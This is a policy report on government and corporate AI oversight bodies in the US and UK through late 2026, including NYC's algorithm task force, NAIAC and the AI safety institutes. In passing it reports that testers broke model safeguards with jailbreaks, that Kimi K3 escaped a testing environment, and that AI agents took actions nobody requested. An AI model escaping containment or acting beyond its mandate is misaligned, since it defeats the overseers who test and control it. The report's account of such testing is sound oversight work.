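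A guaranteed term would have protected the members from Google's management, but it would also have protected James from the petition, and some of the employees who most wanted Google to face outside scrutiny were demanding her removal. Google could have reduced this conflict by letting an independent panel choose the members or by letting the council vote on removing one. Either would have meant giving up some control before the council's first meeting, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Google had offered to do so.

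## Advisory committees in Washington and New York City

Google could close its outside council without anyone else's approval. Governments can make an advisory committee harder to close by establishing it in law, as New York's City Council did in 2018 and Congress did in 2021. Both of those committees still had problems. A third committee, which a cabinet secretary had set up and could close, ended for different reasons.

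### New York's task force never got a list of systems

In 2017 the New York City Council passed a bill to create a task force on the city's use of algorithms, according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019). The bill became Local Law 49 of 2018 and covered "automated decision systems", roughly software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. StateScoop reported that city agencies used algorithms to predict crime, choose buildings to inspect and place students in public schools. The task force's job included working out how to hold agencies accountable for biased algorithms, according to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019).

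The members, who came from city government and outside organisations, could hardly do that without knowing which systems the city had. The City Council's technology committee took evidence on their progress on 4 April 2019. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) was part of that evidence and came from two academics on the task force. The task force had been at work for almost a year, but at a council hearing that month city officials said that they had not yet defined an automated decision system and could not name one for it to study, according to a news article reposted on the blog jainysmith (2019).

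The missing definition and the missing list each made the other harder to produce. Agencies could say that they did not know what to report until somebody defined the term, while the members had no real examples against which to test a definition. A broad definition might cover every spreadsheet in City Hall, and a narrow one might miss a simple scoring formula that decides who gets a home visit. Local Law 49 gave the members no right to demand records. Such a right would have broken the deadlock, because they could have asked the police or the child welfare agency for any records that looked relevant and argued about the definition afterwards. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), an account by a New York advocacy group, describes the police department as resistant to oversight and the city as secretive about the systems it used.

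The task force published its 36-page report in November 2019. Its leading recommendation was a central structure within City Hall to guide agencies in managing their systems. The task force could say little about whether any particular system was unfair. It also noted that its recommendations were only advisory under Local Law 49 (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). Meredith Whittaker, a former member, told WNYC that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

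That is harsh but probably right about the main recommendation, since almost any large organisation with scattered software could use a central office. Whittaker also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that published a rival "shadow report" in December. Richardson edited the shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), in anticipation of the official one, so it does not formally review what the task force wrote. According to PoliticsNY, it describes the task force's public engagement less favourably and suggests more urgent policy changes.

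When the official report came out, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced a new post of algorithms management and policy officer. Richardson called it an effort by the city "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). The post resembled the central structure that the task force had asked for, but the task force may not have changed the mayor's mind. Some of its members worked for the city, and he announced the post alongside the report, so he may have already agreed with a recommendation that his own staff had helped to write.

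### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Federal committees must follow more rules. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act after an inquiry into the growing number of committees and their inconsistent, often opaque practices. The act generally covers any panel that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is from outside the federal government. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) reports that 58% of these committees were required by statute in fiscal year 2023.

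Besides filing a charter, a committee must have members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". It must give notice of its meetings, normally hold them in public, and let people inspect its records. An agency creating a committee on its own initiative must also explain to the General Services Administration, which manages the system, why the committee is essential and why nobody else could do the work.

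These rules protect the public from private lobbying more than they help a committee get information. The act lets outsiders see a committee's papers, but it gives the committee no general right to see the government's papers or a company's. For example, the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies on the security of federal computer systems. Its members get no classified or proprietary information for that work, according to NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* (2025). An AI committee with the same access could not examine an unreleased model unless the developer volunteered it.

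### Homeland Security's board of chief executives

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2024 the department appointed the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia to the board, along with academics and civil-rights leaders. The board's one major product was a voluntary framework, published that November, on how AI developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids should divide responsibility for safety.

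On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of its advisory committees with immediate effect. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The AI board had no members from then until 7 March, when the department formally closed it and seven other bodies, including the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board and the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) gives only one explanation specific to these bodies, which is that closing them was in the department's best interest.

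The department classed the board as discretionary, meaning no law required it to exist. The new secretary, Kristi Noem, had to consult the General Services Administration before closing it but did not need anyone's consent.

Thrift does not fully explain the closures, because Noem was also choosing which advice to keep. On 11 March she decided that renewing a different panel, the Homeland Security Advisory Council, was "necessary for public interest", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*. A new secretary is entitled to make such choices, and even a critical letter to Noem on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers. The letter objected that the department had dismissed everyone without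 replacements ready, which would delay work that the law required. In January, the blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) predicted that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. Its author had served on or worked with two of the department's committees, both of which the department closed in March.

The AI board's closure probably changed little at the companies whose chiefs sat on it. They had other ways to reach the government, and anyone can still follow a voluntary framework. The board's academics and civil-rights leaders likely lost more, because few of them could otherwise expect to meet regularly with the head of Nvidia.

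The same memo did more obvious damage to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the department had created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. In late 2024 the board began investigating the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the memo removed all of the board's members from outside government during the investigation. The March notice did not name this board, so the department had removed its outside members without formally abolishing it. The board existed under an executive order, and nothing guaranteed that members could keep their seats until they finished an investigation.

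### The National AI Advisory Committee since January 2025

Congress gave the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) a much stronger legal basis through an act that became law on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee, which advises the president on subjects from American competitiveness to legal rights. The full text in PolicyRisk's *§9414 National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* also exempts NAIAC from the usual two-year expiry and from filing a new charter every two years.

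But that section does not fix the number of members, set a deadline for appointing them or require any meetings. Those details are in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), which the Commerce Department itself issues. Under the charter, NAIAC has between 9 and 35 members, who serve at the secretary's discretion, and a NIST employee calls its meetings, which take place at least twice a year. These omissions mattered from the start, since the committee's first report was due by January 2022 and the Department of Commerce did not appoint the first 27 members until that year.

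Once it had members, NAIAC was productive for a committee of unpaid volunteers with about $750,000 a year and the equivalent of two full-time staff. By May 2024 it had produced two annual reports, and the first recommended 24 specific actions to the White House (NAIAC, 2024). The archive in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) also lists recommendations on AI safety, scientific research and the protection of civil rights. These documents show that NAIAC was working, but not that its work changed what the White House did.

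Congress also told NAIAC's chair to set up a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose remit included bias, face recognition and the security of police data. In late 2022 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, was still urging the committee to create it. The subcommittee eventually started work, and in September 2024 NAIAC published findings on how police forces should test AI tools in the field. Under the charter, the subcommittee's advice reaches the president only through the full committee, so it couldn't reach the president if NAIAC were empty or inactive.

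NAIAC was still active when Trump took office. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025) scheduled an hour-long online meeting for 28 January, including a vote on a report for the new administration. In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that members had voted on the report, which covered ten subjects, including education, health and law enforcement.

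After that, the official record shows calls for nominations but no sign of a meeting. NIST invited nominations in April 2025 and again in an undated call that refers to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, showed no scheduled meetings and had no list of members. Anyone who wants the members' names has to email the agency.

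Nobody has abolished NAIAC. The Commerce Department ended 14 discretionary committees in February 2025 and four more that September, but its committee list does not mark NAIAC as terminated. The missing list of names does not prove that the seats are empty, since agencies also seek nominations for committees that have members. However, members generally serve for three years, so the terms of most people appointed in 2022 would have ended by 2025 unless the secretary reappointed them. The official pages establish that NAIAC exists in law and was active in early 2025, but they do not establish that it had members in 2026 or give any evidence that it met that year.

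The administration did appoint advisers elsewhere. On 25 March 2026 Trump named the first members of his council on science and technology, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). He had signed the executive order creating it 14 months earlier. A president could end a council created by executive order far more easily than NAIAC, so the delay suggests that slow appointments are not always a sign of hostility.

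A commerce secretary who has no use for NAIAC can stop its work without asking Congress to repeal it. The secretary can let members' terms run out, and NIST can decline to call a meeting. Congress could have made this harder by setting a minimum number of members and a deadline for filling vacancies, or by letting its own leaders appoint some members. These rules would not make a president read the committee's reports, but members whom the secretary had not chosen could at least complain in public if nobody called a meeting.

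### Committees that are meant to end

It can make sense for an advisory committee to be temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* gives several reasons for setting one up, such as letting affected groups be heard or moving a controversial decision out of a heated political arena. A temporary committee can do either. Busy experts may also agree to serve for a year when they would refuse an indefinite appointment, and a committee with an end date has little reason to invent tasks for itself. New York's task force ended after delivering its report, so it should not be faulted for no longer existing.

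Permanent committees have drawbacks too. They take up officials' time, and after a change of government they may keep sending advice to people who did not ask for it. Congress made two years the default life of a federal committee to keep such committees from accumulating.

A temporary committee makes most sense when the question is narrow and a permanent body will act on the answer. It is a poor way to monitor AI systems, because agencies will buy new ones after it disbands. A deadline also gives more leverage to whoever holds the information. Every month New York's task force spent on the definition left it less time to examine real systems, so agencies did not have to refuse it anything outright. The City Council could have kept the task force temporary and still avoided much of this problem by requiring agencies to provide an inventory of their software before its first meeting.

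## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The committees in Washington and New York could only write advice. The US AI Safety Institute also had engineers who could test AI models, but only if companies let them. It has had three names since 2023. By November 2026 it had $10 million a year and no permanent director, while the rest of the government was intervening in the AI industry in ways it never had before.

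### Voluntary agreements and the first tests

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The department put the institute inside NIST to develop standards and tests for AI models, according to *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. Biden's order assigned related work to NIST, but the department itself created the institute, and no statute required it to. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, tried in 2024 to give the institute a legal basis through a spending bill. In March 2025, Brookings was still urging Congress to provide that legal basis.

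In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, introduced Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. The next day she announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, its five working groups covered subjects such as capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The consortium gave a small institute expertise it could not have hired, but some members would help write guidance on how to test their own products.

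In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The US institute published those results on 19 November 2024 and a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI had released the full model. OpenAI could therefore learn of problems before the release, while its customers had to wait for the published evaluation.

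The institute was testing AI models before their release about a year after it was announced, which is less time than Australia spent on its cancelled advisory body. It is much harder to tell whether the companies acted on the test results, because the published evaluation cannot show whether Anthropic strengthened its safeguards afterwards.

### What changed when the institute became CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025 and directed a review of everything agencies had done under it. Revoking the order took away the institute's original instructions but did not close it, because the Commerce Department had created it and could choose to keep it. Kelly left in February, and in June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

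Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic", and the mandates support that view. In 2023 the department wanted standards for safety and security, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and places where researchers could study both emerging risks and "known impacts". The newer mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, drops content authentication and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also covers foreign rivals' systems, including any hidden backdoors in them, and requires the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

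That last duty conflicts with testing, because an institute that defends American companies abroad has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in their products. The narrower focus does have advantages, since companies and officials can probably agree more easily on whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon than on whether it is bad for society.

CAISI also gained access to more companies than its predecessor had. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI would help the General Services Administration evaluate AI before the government buys it. This might have given CAISI some leverage, since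 a company that can ignore a critical report may still want to sell to the government.

On the evidence up to May 2026, the institute had survived the change to a hostile president with its testing work intact, but its leadership was already in trouble.

### Two directors gone in three months

In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. He was out within days, but accounts of how it happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, says the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director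 Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

The accounts disagree about whether Burns had formally started, but that matters little compared with the reason for the objection to him. If the reason was his time at Anthropic, the administration's worry was defensible, because a director fresh from one laboratory would be testing that laboratory's competitors. But few people outside the leading companies know how to test the most advanced models, so ruling out their former staff leaves few candidates. The objection also seems to have been to Anthropic in particular, since nobody reported any concern about Burns's time at OpenAI.

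The department's second choice was Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks" (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also took over as acting director of CAISI.

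Nearly 16 weeks later, the center still had no permanent director, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If the department always meant to replace Fall, it planned badly. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has little time for a small unit, and may be reluctant to defend it when more powerful officials want something different.

### Which results the public can still read

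In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction came shortly after a 2 June executive order gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies.

Under that order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to run a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process, and the NSA director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI's mandate lets it lead only unclassified evaluations. Once the government treated a model's hacking ability as classified, much of CAISI's most important work could move to agencies that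 handle classified information, without any change to its mandate. PYMNTS noted that when the White House later announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed report on the attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker choose a model. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this case but still asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and show American businesses where Chinese models are unsafe. He addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and sent only a copy to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI.

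The halt was less complete than some later descriptions suggest. ABC News wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but CAISI released two assessments in July:

- NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, meaning one that anybody can download and run. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.
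- NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the British institute, found that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model was well behind the best models at hacking.

The institute also still issues guidance. One draft on how to measure the extra help AI gives people attempting a task is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

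However, both July assessments were of Chinese models. In 2024 the institute told the public that an American company's safeguards had failed, and the June instruction appears to rule out findings of that kind. Those are the findings an oversight body most needs to be able to publish, because an American company has more power in Washington than Moonshot AI does.

Even CAISI's assessments of Chinese models came to cover less. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI's missing director and its failure to publish results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (summarised in House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Khanna (2026) argued that CAISI should keep studying how models manipulate their outputs, and pointed out that Kimi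 K3 had since escaped from a testing environment. CAISI's mandate expressly covers "malign foreign influence", so a return to its core duties does not easily explain why it left out those results.

### Closer to the White House

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). NIST changed its general web page on AI the next day, and the page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming seems to have been cosmetic. In May the institute described itself as the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, and that is still the first line of its mandate.

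A change in who directs the institute was more important. The administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. About six months earlier, around the time Burns left, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

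Critics of the move worry that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". This worry is harder to settle because the arrangement is informal, with no order or published rule setting out what the White House may ask for. If an evaluation never appears, outsiders won't know whether Raman, Kratsios or Cairncross held it back or CAISSI didn't finish it.

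The institute was never very independent. It was part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary could have suppressed a report at any time since 2023, and the administration could dismiss its directors at will. It mainly stands to lose the benefit of NIST's reputation as a technical agency with little stake in the outcome of disputes.

The case for moving testers closer to the president is that testers far from decisions tend to have little effect on them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) offers some support. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system and took his concerns to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with whom few NIST scientists could have got a meeting. Wiles does not usually deal with AI policy, but she helped to reopen talks with the company.

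Closeness might also bring money, which CAISI needs. Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios agrees the institute could use more, and that Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish the institute in law, suggests close to $100 million a year. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has also asked for more funding for it. This support is a little awkward, but it suggests that at least one leading developer sees some value in the tests.

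So far the critics have the better evidence. By October, Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved for about half a year, and in that time the institute had lost a director without gaining a permanent replacement and had published less. The promised benefits had not arrived, although Congress budgets slowly and could still approve more money. Both effects could also occur together, since a better-funded CAISI might run excellent tests but share the results only with the White House.

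### Two Anthropic models withdrawn in June

On Friday 12 June 2026, a few days after the reports that CAISI could no longer publish, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, identifies them as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and says that the government limited access to citizens. Anthropic took the models offline for all users, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). This was probably because companies that sell services online do not normally check their customers' citizenship. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the government's move unprecedented.

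The government had more than one reason for the controls. According to the White House's account in Axios, the government first threatened them after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had got access to Mythos. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) attributes the controls to concern about the models' offensive hacking abilities. Bad relations with Anthropic may also have played a part, since a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios that the company had not learned how to talk to the administration. It is unclear whether any test by CAISI contributed to the decision.

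The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis from an American website on national security law. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the United States had ended up with a licensing system in practice. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. This fits the same pattern, since the request had no published legal basis and the companies complied anyway.

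CAISI had no power to demand or withdraw a model, yet its parent department took two of the world's most advanced models away from their users over a weekend. The American government in 2026 therefore had a great deal of power over AI companies, even though its oversight body was weak. That power came from export law, classified testing, and companies' fear of what officials might do if they refused a request.

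Using power this way has some advantages. Export controls take effect at once, while an institute that needs months to test a model and report on it might be too late to stop a dangerous release. Officials can also act on intelligence they could never share with a public body.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check whether the government uses its power sensibly or fairly. The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 4 August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the White House to explain its process, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Democrats were still asking two months later, according to Gold's *Democrats press White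 House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the AI testing framework. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office, one of the two to which CAISSI's senior officials were due to report, issued the refusal.

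A stronger institute would have constrained the government as well as the companies. If CAISI had published its own evaluation of Mythos, readers could have judged whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the controls, and whether competitors' models with similar abilities had avoided them. An administration that wants to keep its options open has little reason to fund such scrutiny, so the institute's weakness may suit it.

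### What was pending in early December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. Deadlines followed on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

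The task force responsible for these dates is not part of CAISSI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and a Democratic and a Republican senator jointly wrote to him to ask for a more comprehensive approach to AI safety.

In January 2027 readers will be able to check whether each of the six companies has named an auditor and someone to lead its safety team, but that would show only that the companies had met the deadline. Readers would learn more from knowing what an auditor may see, whether it can examine unreleased models, and who receives its report. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Readers can also check whether the government publishes those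 standards, given what happened to the testing framework.

None of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI had become law by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

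| Proposal | What sets it apart | What a reader could check later |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It contains no binding federal safety standards | Whether a committee votes on it, and what the regulator would have to prove before blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Whether it gains Republican sponsors, and which models would need approval |
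| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties in ways they did not intend | Whether anyone formally introduces it, and whether the 18-month wait before most measures start survives |

Any of these would give the government's testers a legal power to stop a release, which the institute has lacked under all three of its names. They would do less for its independence, because all three put the regulator in the same department whose secretary invited White House officials to help run CAISI, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably replace its leaders at will. NAIAC's empty calendar is a reason to check the final text for a deadline for appointing those leaders, and CAISI's experience is a reason to check for a duty to publish what they find.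 Obernolte's narrower bill, which would write the existing institute into law, is easier to judge. If it passes, the next budget will show whether Congress has raised funding from $10 million towards the $100 million he thinks the work requires.

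## Two British bodies that were promised a legal basis

Congress may still write the US institute into law. British ministers have twice led people to expect similar legislation, for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and for the UK institute, but neither body had a statutory basis by December 2026. The centre, which was going to monitor how the public sector used algorithms, had by then lost its board, its name and its prospect of independence. The UK institute, which tests private companies' AI models, had become the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models.

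### The powers that the centre never got

The government created the centre in 2018. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, there was early talk of giving it a statutory right to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms and AI. A department that used software to predict welfare fraud, for instance, would have had to answer to people outside its control. A former senior official at the centre told The Record that staff had expected it to leave government and gain a statutory footing, or at least to become an arm's-length body.

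No government introduced a bill, so nobody settled whether the right would have let the centre demand records or only ask for them, or whether departments would have had to reply to its findings. Those details would have mattered more than statutory status itself, because New York's task force was created by law and still could not get a list of the city's systems.

Without powers, the centre produced research and guidance, including a 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions. One of its most mature projects was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools that affect their decisions about people. If every department had used it, Britain would have had roughly the inventory that New York lacked. But departments did not have to use it, and a former member of the centre's advisory board told The Record that central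 government had not adopted it widely. The former member was also "surprised and disappointed" that the government's white paper on AI did not promote the standard.

The former official put this down to ministers losing interest. By 2023 the centre was on its fourth prime minister and its seventh secretary of state, and the official said ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Such turnover would hurt any body waiting for a bill, since each new minister had to decide whether a predecessor's idea deserved time in Parliament. A deeper difficulty was probably that ministers would have had to vote for a statutory centre that would criticise their own departments.

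### Two expert panels closed in one summer

The centre's advisory board consisted of eight outside experts whom ministers had chosen through the standard public appointments process. Around August 2023 officials told members that the board would close, and in September it did. The government made no announcement, but updated the board's web page to say it had closed, without sending an email alert to people who followed the subject. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who was the board's interim chair, told The Record that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand.

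The department replied that it had appointed the members for a fixed term and would now draw on a broader group of experts, including some of the former members. Both points may be true, but the board kept minutes and could raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid, while experts in a pool have to wait for an official to consult them. Australia's government gave its nominees a similar explanation two years later.

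The AI Council had closed in much the same way three months earlier. It was a committee of experts from business, universities and the public sector that had advised ministers since 2019. According to the government's page *AI Council*, it met for the last time on 21 June 2023, and the government planned to invite its members to become individual advisers. Lawrence was also a member.

The council's closure was a smaller loss for oversight. Its aims included promoting the use of AI and tackling "negative perceptions" of it, and its members included executives from DeepMind and Faculty, a British AI company. It had also delivered its main product, a roadmap of recommendations for the national AI strategy, so it may have closed because it had no work left.

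The centre itself lasted a few months longer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had absorbed it earlier in 2023, and in February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which ended any prospect of independence. That same month, the government said it would require central departments to use the transparency standard. This was a policy, not a law, but it gave the standard more force than the centre had ever been able to give it. However, no outside board remained to complain if departments filled in the forms badly.

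### How the UK institute began and what its tests found

While it was closing these panels, the government was funding a £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had launched it and put Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist, in charge. The taskforce worried about what advanced models might soon do, such as help people make biological weapons, whereas the centre had studied tools that public bodies already used. Lawrence thought the taskforce's interest in artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing" that gave little guidance on what to do now.

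The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which excluded much of what the centre had studied.

The institute has used its money well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting leading technical staff to government at lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

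In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, the institute said that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that its testers were taking longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. The time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), the testers have more recently caught AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked them to take.

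Some evidence suggests that companies listened. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses they had fixed after British and American government testers reported them. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but fixing a specific flaw after a specific report is close to what the "heeded" step requires. Evidence of bigger concessions, such as delaying a release because British testers objected, is much harder to find.

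Voluntary access was patchy from the start. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

### A promised bill and an abolished department

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government set out its planned legislation in the King's Speech that month and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements with the institute legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

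Ministers did not introduce the bill. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer said that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said this was because Britain feared impeding growth, and that it pointed to Europe as a warning. The American government's hostility to foreign regulation of its technology companies probably contributed, since Britain wanted good relations with Trump and nearly all the companies the bill would have covered are American.

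The government has not ruled out a law. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a committee chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Neither phrase commits him to a date or a particular power.

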